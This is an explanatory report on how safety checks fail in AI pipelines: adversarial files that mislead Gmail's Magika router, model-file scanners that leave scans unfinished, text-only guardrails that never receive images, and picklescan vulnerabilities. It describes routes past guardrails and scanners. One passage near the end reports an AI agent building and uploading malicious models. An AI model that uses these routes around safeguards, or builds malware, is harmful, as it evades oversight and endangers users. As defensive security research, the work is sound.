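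The defence held up better because an attacker could not cover all the possible keys. A few thousand imitations had been enough to overcome the secret slices, but an AES key has at least 2¹²⁸ possible values. An imitation with the wrong key learns from differently scrambled bytes, so an alteration that fools it is unlikely to fool the private model. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker 512 imitations, each with a different key, but the attacker still had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Some of those successes may not have come from transfer, since changing many bytes at random also causes mistakes. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

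The figures before and after the repair come from different tests. The 13-byte result is for an attacker who has the production model and covers seven common formats, while the 50-byte result is for an attacker who does not have the model and covers the study's wider set of 1,130 files, ten for each type. Some of the improvement therefore comes from keeping the production model private. Against a well-resourced attacker, privacy probably accounts for only a small part of the improvement, because retraining the model alone gave little protection against attacks that used many imitations of it.

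Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the number of altered bytes is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. A person may notice a large alteration to a picture, but nobody looks at the raw bytes of an attachment, and a malicious file with 1,000 altered bytes is just as harmful if it still works. The success rate probably matters more, because even at 20%, a sender who can try many different files may get one past the router.

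An attacker who obtained both the key and the private model could still mislead the router, and one who could test a very large number of files on the live system might too. Replacing a leaked key would require retraining the network, because it was trained on bytes scrambled with the old key.

### How far the result reaches

A router that infers file types from content relies on its classifier instead of the sender's label, but the sender still chooses every byte the classifier reads. The experiment shows that the classifier can be unreliable even when it is very accurate on ordinary files.

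The experiment is much weaker evidence about how often malware could get through Gmail. The 90% figure counts the router's mistakes, not delivered malware. Nasr and colleagues describe one test of the whole pipeline, in which a malicious PDF reached a second account they controlled. They chose a PDF that popular antivirus products did not detect, so the signature stage was unlikely to stop it. They did not measure how often the wrong specialised scanner would catch a misrouted file.

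Gmail has other file-type rules besides Magika. It blocks some attachments based on their extensions, and it appears to send files with a PDF extension to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's output. The demonstration worked only when these rules did not decide the route, and the conditions this required might also make a recipient less likely to open the file. Here a rule based on declared metadata gave protection that the inferred type did not, which is a reason to consider using both.

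Nasr and colleagues accept that real attackers seldom use adversarial examples, because there is usually an easier method. They argue that Gmail's router was an exception, since misleading a small network took less work than hiding malware from a specialised scanner. That is plausible, but they give no evidence that attackers had noticed this. Other companies may well rely on similar routers, but the study covered only one system, so it cannot show how many do or how easily those routers fail.

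### Whether to publish a router

Google published Magika to help other developers identify files and to give researchers a reliable tool. The obvious objection is that publishing it also gave attackers a copy of a component that protects Gmail. Hong and colleagues' results strengthen this objection because they suggest that publishing even a different version of a private model can help attackers.

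Nasr and colleagues accept that publication may have made attacks easier, but argue that it also let researchers find the weakness in a real system and develop a fix. They recommend keeping a small secret, such as a key, rather than hiding the whole design. This is the same idea as open design, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, under which security should not depend on attackers not knowing how a mechanism works. In the experiment, the attacker knew how the keyed router worked and still had little success without the key. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the public model gives an attacker no advantage against a private model defended this way.

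Their argument is convincing for Gmail, but less so for other users of Magika. Attackers can study the public model directly, and Gmail's secret key doesn't protect anyone else who runs it. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) reported more than a million downloads a month. Nasr and colleagues released the code for their defence, but not the training data, which is proprietary. Another organisation would have to collect millions of files and train its own keyed model, which a large company could do but many small ones probably couldn't.

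Nasr and colleagues also kept their attack code private, offering access only to universities that ask. This makes it harder for criminals to copy the work and for outsiders to repeat it. Gmail's production model and key are secret too, so nobody outside Google can easily check the 50-byte result on the system Gmail uses.

### Later versions and a rival

Magika 1.0, which Google released in November 2025, recognises more than 200 file types. The new ones include PyTorch and ONNX, two formats for AI models. A model hub could use Magika to send PyTorch files, which often contain pickle data, to a pickle scanner whatever their names. The training data grew to more than 3 terabytes, and Google used its Gemini model to create examples of rare types. Google did not discuss resistance to deliberately altered files in the release announcement.

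According to Google's *Magika* project page, users can now choose how confident the model must be before it gives a specific type. A router could use the strictest setting and hold or fully scan any file that gets only a generic label. That would help with files that Magika classifies with low confidence, but not with files altered so that it gives the wrong type with high confidence.

A later comparison shows how much an accuracy score depends on the test files. In *Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification*, Nandan, Brautbar and Raff (2026) tested Magika 1.0.1 on 54 types of text and code file against Labeler, a rival they developed at the security company CrowdStrike. Labeler's average F1 score was 0.98 and Magika's was 0.91. Magika scored only 0.63 on web pages and 0.31 on plain text. Plain text was hard for both tools because many of the text files contained pieces of code.

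Labeler had some advantage because its training and test files came from the same collection and Magika did not support a few of the file types. Even so, a router with an F1 score of 99% on one set of files can do noticeably worse on another, even without an attacker. Nandan and colleagues criticise signature-based tools because attackers can easily mislead them, but they did not test how well Labeler or Magika classifies files that someone has altered to mislead it.

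## Experiments on checks that do not finish or never receive the input

The Gmail experiment counted files that a router sent to the wrong scanner. But a file can also reach the right scanner and get no verdict, and a guardrail can pass a message without receiving the dangerous part. Accuracy scores tend not to reflect either problem, because they cover only the verdicts a check returned on the input it received. Two experiments from August 2026 measured these failures, one in scanners for model files and the other in guardrails for text and images.

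### Three scanners on the same files

Lan and colleagues at eBay ran the open-source scanners ModelScan, ModelAudit and Fickling on their 170 synthetic files. They grouped the files into 145 families so that renamed copies of one file would not count as separate evidence. Seventy families were malicious, 65 were harmless, and ten consisted of damaged files that they chose not to label. Their accuracy figures therefore cover only the 135 labeled families.

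The experiments measured coverage, completion and decision rate separately. Coverage is the share of families that a scanner does not reject as an unsupported type. Completion is the share of families for which the scanner's analysis finishes. The decision rate is the share of labelled families for which the scanner returns a verdict of malicious or clean. A scan can complete without a decision, for instance if it finds only that a file has an odd structure.

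The decision rate is D/135, where

D = TP + FP + TN + FN.

True positives (TP) are malicious families that the scanner flagged, and false positives (FP) are harmless families that it flagged. True negatives (TN) are harmless families that it cleared, and false negatives (FN) are malicious families that it cleared. Precision, TP/(TP + FP), and recall, TP/(TP + FN), use these counts. A file without a verdict appears in none of them, so a scanner can leave any number of files undecided without lowering its precision or recall.

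ModelScan was correct every time it returned a verdict, flagging 22 malicious families and clearing 45 harmless ones, for a perfect F1 score. But those 67 verdicts cover only 49.6% of the labelled families. Its scans of 48 malicious families, 20 harmless ones and all ten damaged ones did not finish. If the unfinished malicious families count as misses, its recall falls from 100% to 31%.

Coverage would not have revealed this, because ModelScan never reported an unsupported type and so had 100% coverage. Lan and colleagues warn that full coverage doesn't show that ModelScan can analyse everything it accepts. Allowing more time would probably not have helped much. Each run had a limit of 60 seconds, and 95% ended within 16.3 seconds, so at most about nine of the 170 runs can have run out of time.

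ModelAudit returned a verdict on all 135 labelled families. Fickling returned one on 110, or 81.5%, and reported the other 25 as unsupported. Both tools finished analyzing the ten damaged families but reported results other than security findings. A pipeline that blocks only security findings would let those files through, while a default-deny pipeline using ModelScan could hold them because the scans did not finish.

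### What each default costs

These counts give the error rates of default-permit and default-deny pipelines. With ModelScan alone, a default-permit pipeline admits the 48 of 70 malicious families (69%) whose scans did not finish, and stops no harmless ones. A default-deny pipeline admits no malicious families but stops the 20 of 65 harmless ones (31%) whose scans did not finish. The table extends the calculation to other arrangements.

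| Arrangement | Malicious families admitted (of 70) | Harmless families stopped (of 65) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan; unfinished scans pass | 48 (69%) | 0 |
| ModelScan; pipeline holds unfinished scans | 0 | 20 (31%) |
| ModelScan; ModelAudit decides unfinished scans | 0 | 20 (31%) |
| Fickling; unsupported files pass | 10 (14%) | 50 (77%) |
| Fickling; pipeline holds unsupported files | 0 | 65 (100%) |
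| ModelAudit alone | 0 | 60 (92%) |
| All three; any warning stops the file | 0 | 60 (92%) |

Default-deny works well with ModelScan partly because every malicious family it missed came with a sign that the scan was unfinished, but the pipeline has to recognise that sign. Lan and colleagues wrote separate software to interpret each scanner's output and reviewed all 510 results. They also kept valid detections from runs that ended with an error code. A cruder pipeline could discard those detections, or treat the absence of a warning as a clean result, unintentionally becoming default-permit.

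Default-deny would be useless with Fickling, which flagged every harmless family it could analyse and did not support the rest. A pipeline that relied on Fickling alone and held unsupported files would not clear any of these families. Default-deny is practical only if the check can clear a reasonable share of harmless items.

The trade-off between the two defaults also depends on how rare malicious files are. Suppose that 100 files in 100,000 are malicious and that ModelScan leaves the same proportions unfinished as in the experiment. Default-permit would then admit about 69 malicious files. Default-deny would stop them but also hold about 30,700 harmless files, or nearly 450 for each malicious one stopped. This is only an illustration, because real uploads may be much easier or harder for ModelScan to analyse than the files in the experiment.

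### What a second scanner adds

Sending the unfinished files to a second scanner did not reduce the number of held files. ModelAudit flagged all 48 malicious families that ModelScan had left unfinished, but it also flagged all 20 harmless ones, so the outcome was the same as holding everything without a second scan. The second scan does give the reviewer a specific warning to look at, and it adds about one second of scanning per file.

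Running both scanners on every file would block more harmless files if a warning from either one were enough to block a file. ModelAudit would flag 40 of the 45 harmless families that ModelScan correctly cleared, raising the number of harmless families blocked from 20 to 60. If both scanners had to flag a file before the pipeline blocked it, the pipeline would catch only the 22 malicious families that ModelScan flagged.

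Adding Fickling to the other two scanners caught no malicious family that both had missed and raised no new false alarms. But Fickling caught all 48 malicious families on which ModelScan did not finish, and it was by far the fastest of the three, so it could be a useful backup when another scanner fails.

Whether ModelAudit's 60 warnings on harmless files were mistakes depends on the policy for files that can run code. The flagged files contained custom objects that could run code on loading, although that code was benign. Lan and colleagues counted a warning as false if the file did no harm, while ModelAudit and Fickling flag the ability to run code. A company that bans all such files would consider the warnings correct, but a public hub that allows custom objects would have to turn away a lot of legitimate work if it acted on them.

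### The renaming test

Lan and colleagues also tested declared metadata directly by giving files misleading extensions, or none, without changing their contents. Every decision stayed the same in 15 comparisons, which covered five malicious pickle families and all three scanners. The scanners did not depend on the extension, at least for these files.

The test did not include the router. Lan and colleagues started each scanner on each file themselves, but a pipeline that chooses scanners by extension might never have started the right one. The sample is also small, with only 15 comparisons. Even if these were independent, a run with no failures would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 18% at the usual 95% confidence level. They are not fully independent, because the same five families went to all three scanners. Lan and colleagues add that the test gives no evidence about files with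 disguised or repackaged contents.

The whole benchmark has similar limits. It covers one version each of three scanners and excludes formats such as safetensors and ONNX. Its malicious files were not tailored to the scanners' weaknesses, as a real attacker's might be. ModelScan's decision rate of 49.6% is therefore not an estimate of its rate on a real hub, where scanners also disagree with one another. The benchmark does show that a scanner can have a perfect F1 score while reaching a decision on fewer than half of the files it receives.

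### Guardrails that never received the image

ModelScan's failures were visible, but a guardrail that receives only part of a message may return an ordinary verdict with no sign that anything is missing. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three guardrails placed in front of models that accept both text and images. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 accept only text, while GuardReasoner-VL also accepts images.

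The two text-only guardrails blocked 100 and 81 of 100 harmful requests sent as text, but none of the same requests sent through the image channel. GuardReasoner-VL blocked 99 either way.

A score of zero could mean that the text-only guardrails are very bad at judging images. To find out, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with 200 harmless requests. One hundred were ordinary, and the other hundred came from a set of requests that guardrails tend to block by mistake. The table shows how many of each hundred the guardrails blocked.

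| Guardrail | Channel | Harmful | Harmless but difficult | Ordinary harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | text | 100 | 78 | 13 |
| WildGuard | image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | text | 81 | 10 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | text | 99 | 76 | 14 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | image | 99 | 81 | 11 |

In the image channel, both text-only guardrails gave the same answer to all 300 requests. Zhang and colleagues measure discrimination as the number of harmful requests blocked minus the number of harmless ones blocked. With ordinary harmless requests, WildGuard's discrimination was 87 in text and zero in images. A merely inaccurate classifier would still sometimes respond to differences between inputs.

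The two guardrails missed these requests because they cannot accept images, and the test software removed the image before calling them. Training them on more examples or adjusting their thresholds would not help. In the miss-rate formula, s′ is zero for these requests. The term a, the share for which the check reports that it has no verdict, is also zero, because the guardrails judged the remaining text and let the requests through. A default-deny rule would therefore not have caught the problem. The pipeline would have needed a separate record of which modalities each guardrail accepts.

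GuardReasoner-VL blocked only 11 of 100 ordinary harmless requests in the image channel, so its equal success at catching harmful requests in both channels did not come from blocking everything. However, it blocked 81 of the difficult harmless requests in the image channel, about as many as it and WildGuard blocked in text. Extending the check to images thus brought the usual false alarms into a channel that previously had none.

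### How the model's refusals hid the gap

An ordinary safety test could easily have missed this failure, because the model behind the guardrail may refuse a harmful request itself. Zhang and colleagues separated the guardrail's blocks from the model's own refusals. The two can be distinguished exactly because these guardrails return a fixed message when they block a request, and the model never answers.

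In tests with InternVL3-8B, a small open model, and requests in the image channel, the pipeline refused all 100 requests when it used GuardReasoner-VL and 91 when it used a text-only guardrail. GuardReasoner-VL produced 99 of the 100 refusals, but the text-only guardrail produced none of the 91.

Pixtral-12B, another open model, refuses far fewer of these requests. Without a guardrail, it gave harmful answers to 60% of the requests in the image channel. The figure was 59% with WildGuard, 61% with Llama Guard 3, and 2% with GuardReasoner-VL. In the text channel, WildGuard cut harmful answers from 45% to zero. A company that tested WildGuard with InternVL3-8B would have seen harmful answers to 7% of image requests. If it later switched to Pixtral-12B, the rate would rise to 59% with the same guardrail.

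Evaluators can also hide a gap by testing a guardrail on input it would not receive in use. Zhang and colleagues tested WildGuard on text requests that an attacker had disguised. It blocked 28 to 30 of 100 when it received the disguised requests, as a deployed guardrail would, and 98 when it received the originals. The pipeline's share of harmful answers was 25% to 48% when WildGuard received the disguised requests and 1% when it received the originals. A table of results could still describe the two tests identically.

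This mistake is easy to make because some test software stores the original request next to the disguised one. Zhang and colleagues inspected four other released test programs and a benchmark, and found that several kept both versions. They found no published result that the practice had inflated, so the mistake is a risk rather than a known error across the field.

### A check that runs only when there is an image

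Zhang and colleagues' work also includes an example of routing by modality, the published defence ECSO. ECSO prompts a model to judge whether its own answer is harmful and, if so, to write a safer one. It does this only when the user's message includes an image, and otherwise returns the model's first answer unchanged.

On disguised text requests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave harmful answers 69% of the time without a defence and 68% with ECSO, and all 100 responses were identical with and without it. When Zhang and colleagues attached an unrelated image, the rate with ECSO fell to 5%. A blank image worked about as well in further tests, so the presence of an image, rather than its content, triggered a check that would otherwise not have run.

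The fall to 5% overstates ECSO's value, because in that test ECSO also received the original request. When it received only the disguised version, attaching the image reduced harmful answers by 3 percentage points, which could be chance. The routing fault remains in either case, because whether the check runs depends on something the sender controls that has little to do with whether the request is harmful.

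Like the scanner benchmark, this study is small. It covers three guardrails, 100 requests per test, and models that are either small or no longer current. The tests with harmless requests used only one model. Zhang and colleagues do not extend their explanation to commercial guardrails that outsiders cannot inspect, or to pipelines that extract text from images before calling a text-only guardrail. The zeros are more reliable than the other figures because a guardrail that never receives an image cannot respond to it at any sample size.

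### Guardrails for every modality

The obvious fix is a guardrail that accepts every type of input the model accepts. In *OMNIGUARD*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) built one for text, images, video and audio. OmniGuard labels each input safe or unsafe, identifies the kind of harm and explains its decision. The researchers trained two versions, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, on more than 210,000 examples.

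OmniGuard's results vary a lot between modalities. The larger version had an average F1 score of 77% on text and 75% on images. On two video tests it scored 91% and 72%. For audio, it scored 88% on synthetic speech made from written prompts, but only 44% on a separate dataset of toxic speech. A pipeline designer who saw only the label "supports audio" would not know about that difference.

In the same study, Llama Guard 3 Vision, an earlier guardrail that does accept images, also gave constant output, labelling every item safe in three image-only tests. Its F1 score was zero, but its average accuracy was 64% because most of the images were harmless. Meta designed it to judge conversations about images rather than images alone. A guardrail that receives the right modality may therefore still fail if the input comes in an unfamiliar combination, such as an image without a conversation.

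A guardrail may not need safety training in every modality. Zhu, Wen and colleagues retrained OmniGuard four times, leaving out one modality's examples each time. It averaged 81% accuracy on the missing modality and 84% on those it had trained on. OmniGuard starts from a general model that already processes all four modalities, so it could apply some of what it learned from one to another. WildGuard could not do this with images because it never receives them.

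In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach with 181,000 training examples. The 7-billion-parameter version of their guardrail had average F1 scores of 82% on text, 92% on images, 81% on video and 86% on audio. They compared it with a dozen text-only guardrails and left those guardrails' results for other modalities blank, which is more informative than a score of zero and much more informative than a verdict of "safe".

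They also criticise the common practice of transcribing speech and sending the text to an ordinary guardrail. The transcript leaves out tone of voice and background sounds, so the guardrail checks only the words, even though the other sounds may be what makes a recording harmful. Neither OmniGuard nor GuardReasoner-Omni has been tested much on inputs that mix several modalities, because few suitable datasets exist.

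Writing an explanation for every decision takes time, which Zhu, Wen and colleagues list as a limitation of OmniGuard. GuardReasoner-Omni's developers rewarded shorter explanations in training and cut the average response from about 280 tokens (pieces of words) to 177 without losing accuracy. *SingGuard* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a guardrail that writes an explanation only when necessary. The guardrail checks text and images but not audio or video.

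SingGuard has a fast mode that gives a direct answer, a slow mode that goes through the safety rules one by one, and a hybrid mode that starts fast and continues only if it is unsure. In the hybrid mode, it first chooses a label y, either safe or unsafe, and calculates its confidence as

s(y) = p(y) / (p(safe) + p(unsafe)),

where p is the probability that the model gives each label. If s(y) reaches a threshold set by the operator, SingGuard stops there. This is a router inside a guardrail, and it has the same weakness as Magika's confidence thresholds, since a confident mistake never reaches the slower check. The slow check can also be less independent than it looks. SingGuard's developers found that its later reasoning could simply justify the first label, and they changed the training to reduce this effect.

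OmniGuard and SingGuard have no third label for an input that did not arrive or that they cannot analyse. If a fault elsewhere in the pipeline removed an image, either could reasonably label the remaining text safe. Broader guardrails make such gaps less common but don't report the ones that remain.

### False alarms across modalities

The developers of these guardrails tested them mainly on harm detection. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) is an independent comparison that also measures false alarms. The benchmark contains more than 183,000 samples from 37 sources, and the main results cover seven general-purpose models and eight guardrails.

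One test paired harmless images, recordings and videos with harmless questions worded like known attacks. On average, the 15 systems wrongly flagged 46% of the image inputs, 29% of the audio inputs and 39% of the video inputs. Another test replaced the content with blank images, silence or filler text. A system that flags these is reacting to something other than harmful content. The table compares three guardrails with MiMo-V2.5, a much larger general-purpose model that had the best overall score.

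| System | Score on ordinary harmful inputs (of 100) | Harmless images with suspicious wording flagged | Blank images flagged | Harmful videos without text caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard-7B | 74 | 3% | 0% | 26% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 90 | 74% | 0% | 8% |
| MultiGuard | 72 | 84% | 79% | 98% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 86 | 25% | 0% | 65% |

OmniGuard rarely raised false alarms but missed more harmful inputs than GuardReasoner-Omni did. Besides raising false alarms over suspicious wording, GuardReasoner-Omni's two versions flagged 59% and 47% of ordinary questions about harmless videos. Anyone who chose between the two on detection scores alone would probably pick GuardReasoner-Omni, and might then find that users often could not ask about their own videos.

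MultiGuard caught 98% of the harmful videos but also flagged 55% of blank ones. This figure comes from a version that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, so it may not reflect the original. The smallest general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, scored 84 on ordinary harmful inputs, ten points more than OmniGuard-7B, but it flagged 99% of blank images and 93% of ordinary harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues found nearly the reverse with WildGuard, which passed every image request regardless of its content.

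Extra training did not remove the trade-off. When Wang and colleagues trained the general-purpose model Qwen3-Omni-30B as a guardrail, its score on attacks designed to get past safeguards rose by 21 points, but its average score on the two false-alarm tests fell by 12. Another model, MiniCPM-o-4.5, gained 48 points on the attacks and lost 31 on the false-alarm tests. False alarms can also be useful to an attacker, because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, someone who can't get a harmful answer from a system may still be able to make it refuse ordinary requests.

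The systems did worst on video. They caught an average of 42% of harmful videos that came without text, compared with 86% to 90% for text, images or audio alone. The versions of OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni caught between 8% and 31%, even though both had done well on video in their developers' own tests. Wang and colleagues used language models to help label some of the benchmark, and most of the systems they tested are small. Larger models generally raised fewer false alarms, so newer models may do better.

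Some dangers are apparent only when two modalities are examined together. Zhu, Wen and colleagues give the example of the words "I want to fly" with a picture of a person on a rooftop. A router that sent the text to one check and the picture to another could get two correct verdicts of "safe" and still miss the risk of suicide. Guardrails that receive both parts can detect the connection, but often don't. On a set of 150 text-and-image pairs of this kind, the systems in Omni-UBench caught 39% on average. GuardReasoner-Omni-7B caught 73%, and OmniGuard-7B caught 8%.

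## Vulnerability reports on AI model scanners

Picklescan, the open-source scanner that Hugging Face uses on pickle files, has had faults that produced both kinds of missing verdict. One fault made it skip files with unexpected extensions and report nothing wrong. The other made it choose the wrong parser for a file, hit an error and stop. The maintainer has fixed both faults, and each has an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, a public catalogue of known software flaws.

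### Files that the scanner never examined

PyTorch, a popular library for building AI models, usually saves a model as an archive of several files. The scanner Picklescan, in versions up to 0.0.21, used the extensions of these files to decide which ones to scan. According to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), which lists the fault as CVE-2025-1889, the scanner skipped malicious pickle files with non-standard extensions, so the model could appear safe. Trevor Madge of the security company Sonatype found the fault, and the record appeared in March 2025.

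Picklescan did its own routing. It had no check for files with an unfamiliar extension, and its result for them looked the same as for a file it had checked and found nothing in. Because the scan didn't crash, a pipeline that held every model whose scan failed would still have let this one through. In the miss-rate formula, a, the rate at which the check reports having no verdict, was zero.

Sonatype's *CVE-2025-1889* recommended that picklescan examine every file in the archive and recognise pickles by their content. The release notes reproduced in Safety CLI's *Picklescan* show that version 0.0.22 widened the scan's scope by addressing the failure to detect dangerous functions in pickle files with non-standard extensions.

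Hugging Face's own pickle scan still depended on file names later in 2025. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded one malicious pickle file under several extensions, and the hub flagged it under some but labelled it "not a pickle" under others. They did not establish whether picklescan or the hub's own software was responsible. A fix to a scanner's code has no effect on a hub until the hub installs it, and an advisory doesn't record the date of installation.

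### A scan that stopped with an error

The second fault, CVE-2025-10155, affected picklescan versions up to 0.0.30. Picklescan chose its parser by file extension, so it tried to read any file with an extension associated with PyTorch as a PyTorch file. GitLab's *CVE-2025-10155* (2025) explains that when an ordinary pickle file had such an extension, the PyTorch parser failed and picklescan stopped without trying its ordinary pickle parser. PyTorch could still load the file, because it identifies the type from the content.

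The code excerpt in the advisory on GCVE shows that this time the scanner returned an error flag along with an empty list of findings. A pipeline that checked the flag could have held the file, while one that only counted findings would have counted zero. Default-deny would therefore have worked against this fault, though not against the first one.

The maintainer's documentation leaves whoever runs the scanner to decide how to handle a failed scan. PyPI's *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, which describes version 1.0.4, lists separate exit codes for scans that found no malware, found malware or failed. *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025), from JFrog, the company that reported the fault, advises organisations to remove any model whose scan fails for any reason.

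The advisory suggested trying the PyTorch parser when the file has a PyTorch extension, then scanning the file as an ordinary pickle whatever the first parser returned. A misleading extension could then add a scan but not remove one. JFrog reported the fault on 29 June 2025, and version 0.0.31 fixed it on 2 September. JFrog thanked the maintainer for acting promptly and waited until December to publish its account.

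### Why the severity scores disagree

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws from 0 to 10. JFrog scored CVE-2025-10155 at 9.3 under version 4.0, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it at 7.8 under version 3.1, according to GCVE (2025). For CVE-2025-1889, the version 3.1 score is higher than the version 4.0 score.

| Fault | Scorer and version | Score | Route of attack | User action | Impact |
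|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-1889 | Sonatype, 4.0 | 5.3 | network | passive | low |
| CVE-2025-1889 | NVD, 3.1 | 9.8 | network | none | high |
| CVE-2025-10155 | JFrog, 4.0 | 9.3 | network | none | high |
| CVE-2025-10155 | NVD, 3.1 | 7.8 | local | required | high |

Differences between versions of the scale explain little of the variation in scores. NVD's two assessments use the same version, and the score drops from 9.8 to 7.8 only because they differ on the route of attack and whether a user must act. JFrog's assumptions about CVE-2025-10155 would also have produced 9.8 on the older version.

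The assessors disagree about what counts as the attack. A malicious model can reach a scanner over the network without anyone's help, which fits JFrog's assessment. But it does harm only when somebody loads it on a computer, which fits NVD's. Sonatype scored the first fault much lower, apparently because it counted only the damage to the scanner's result and not what the malicious file might do afterwards. Each reading is defensible, so the scores don't reliably show which fault was worse.

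### Later faults of the same kinds

Other reports describe scans that ended early or scanners that read a file differently from its loader. In March 2025, GitLab's *CVE-2025-1945* (2025) described irregular archives that made picklescan fail but that PyTorch still loaded. Miggo, another vulnerability database, explains that the fix replaced a strict archive reader with a more tolerant one. Six months later, GitLab's *CVE-2025-10156* (2025) described another irregularity that stopped the scanner but often did not stop PyTorch. The table lists these faults and two others from releasealert.dev's *mmaitre314/picklescan*.

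| Fault | What went wrong | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-1889 | Scanner ignored files with unexpected extensions | 0.0.22 |
| CVE-2025-1945 | Scanner failed on irregular archives | 0.0.23 |
| Error in reading pickle instructions | Scanner met an unexpected error | 0.0.27 |
| CVE-2025-10155 | Scanner used the wrong parser and stopped | 0.0.31 |
| CVE-2025-10156 | Scanner stopped when an archive failed an integrity check | 0.0.31 |
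| Mismatch over a type marker | Scanner and PyTorch disagreed about what marks a PyTorch file | 1.0.3 |

In the archive faults, a strict checker sits in front of a tolerant consumer. Making the checker tolerate one irregularity does not help with the next, as the two reports six months apart suggest. JFrog argues that picklescan must interpret a file exactly as PyTorch would, an equivalence that Sassaman and colleagues considered very hard to guarantee. Holding every file whose scan fails would also cover irregularities that nobody has found yet.

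The type-marker fault is harder to deal with. According to GitLab, the scanner and the loader read the marker in different ways and could get different results. This is a parser differential in the step that identifies the type, so replacing the extension with an inferred type would not have prevented it.

Most reports about picklescan, however, do not concern routing. Of 14 faults that releasealert.dev describes, ten involve dangerous functions that the scanner read but failed to recognise, usually because its blocklist did not include them. These faults lower s in the miss-rate formula.

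### Whether attackers used such faults

*mmaitre314 picklescan Vulnerabilities* lists 58 CVE records for picklescan since 2025. Fifty-four have a public exploit, but none appears in the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The large number probably reflects how closely researchers have examined picklescan.

The empty catalogue is only weak evidence that attackers have not used the faults, because a successful attack on a scanner produces no warning for anyone to investigate. CISA's notes on the two central cases also date from the day each record appeared, when CISA listed no exploitation of the first and only a proof of concept for the second. GCVE's page on CVE-2025-10155 shows an October 2026 forecast of about a 0.8% chance of exploitation, which is a statistical estimate rather than a record of observed attacks and, on the standard definition,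 covers the next 30 days.

In January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face that the hub had not flagged as unsafe. Picklescan seems to have missed them for two reasons. They came in a type of archive that it probably could not open, and the pickle files inside were damaged. When ReversingLabs tested a damaged file of its own, picklescan returned an error and missed the dangerous function. A damaged file can still do harm, because a pickle loader works through the file in order and may run malicious code before loading fails.

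Hugging Face removed both models within 24 hours and changed picklescan to detect threats in damaged pickle files, as CNCF's *nullifAI* also records. Picklescan 0.0.20 added support for the archive type. ReversingLabs reported no victims and thought the models looked like a test of a technique. PyTorch's standard loading function could not open the archives either.

According to ReversingLabs, Hugging Face saw three options: ban pickle files, do nothing, or allow them with the best protection it could provide. It chose the third, which keeps a widely used format available but commits the hub to fixing its scanners as researchers and attackers find new gaps.

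ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a more recent case, in which JFrog investigated an account that published malicious models on 24 November 2026. JFrog concluded that an AI agent had built and uploaded them for an unidentified person. One model hid its code in both pickle files and program files. Another, published five hours later, contained no weights, only program files and settings, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine. Hugging Face gave no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

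The model without weights could run its code only if the user had allowed it to, but this permission check can also fail. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three flaws in the hub's diffusers library that let a malicious repository run code despite a safeguard against custom code. The flaws were in the loading software, so repairing a scanner would not have removed them.

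### Several scanners on one hub

Another of Hugging Face's scanners can sometimes catch what picklescan misses. With the hub's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded 11 test files and recorded the results from all four scanners: picklescan, ClamAV, Protect AI's and JFrog's. The malicious files were undisguised, working demonstrations of loading flaws. The hub's final label for a file is the most severe result from any scanner.

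| Test files | Final label "Unsafe" | Final label "Safe" | No final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 malicious | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 harmless | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The two malicious files that the hub marked "Safe" used the format of Skops, a library that Hugging Face introduced as a more secure way to share models. None of the four scanners supported it. Picklescan returned "not a pickle", JFrog's scanner returned "not a model", and the other two returned "No issue". Because none of these results was a warning, the hub labelled the files "Safe". This is the same failure as CVE-2025-1889, but here the hub made the mistake when it combined the scanners' results. JFrog's "not a model" suggested that the scanner had not analysed the file, but "No issue" gave no indication of this.

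The hub handled an unfinished scan better. JFrog's scanner left one malicious file in a queue, even after the researchers uploaded it again, and the hub gave the file no final label. Users would not have seen a label wrongly calling the file safe, but the missing label would not have stopped them from downloading it.

Using several scanners helped, since Protect AI's and JFrog's each cleared one malicious Keras file that the other flagged. But taking the most severe result also let a false alarm from any one scanner decide the outcome, as in the eBay benchmark. Two of the harmless files contained a Keras component that can hold custom code, although here it did nothing. Protect AI's scanner marked them suspicious, and JFrog's marked them unsafe and wrongly reported the code as malicious. Digregorio and colleagues worry that such false warnings will lead users to ignore real ones.

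Eleven files chosen to test particular flaws cannot give a detection rate for the hub. The researchers also ran the tests several weeks after publishing the flaws, so the scanners' makers had some time to respond. Protect AI had already added a rule covering one of the flaws.

### Flaws in the loaders themselves

When a scanner misses a malicious file, the loader is the last barrier. Digregorio and colleagues compared 13 ways of saving models across five popular machine-learning libraries: Keras, TensorFlow, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost. Six can, by design, run arbitrary code when a model is loaded. Three of the other seven store only weights, so the user must get the rest of the model elsewhere and trust that source too. The remaining four are designed to limit what a complete model can contain or do. They include Keras's "safe mode" and Skops, which works with scikit-learn.

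The hubs offered little further protection. Kaggle relied partly on running models in isolated online workspaces, while PyTorch Hub ran code directly from GitHub repositories. TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub left security largely to the libraries.

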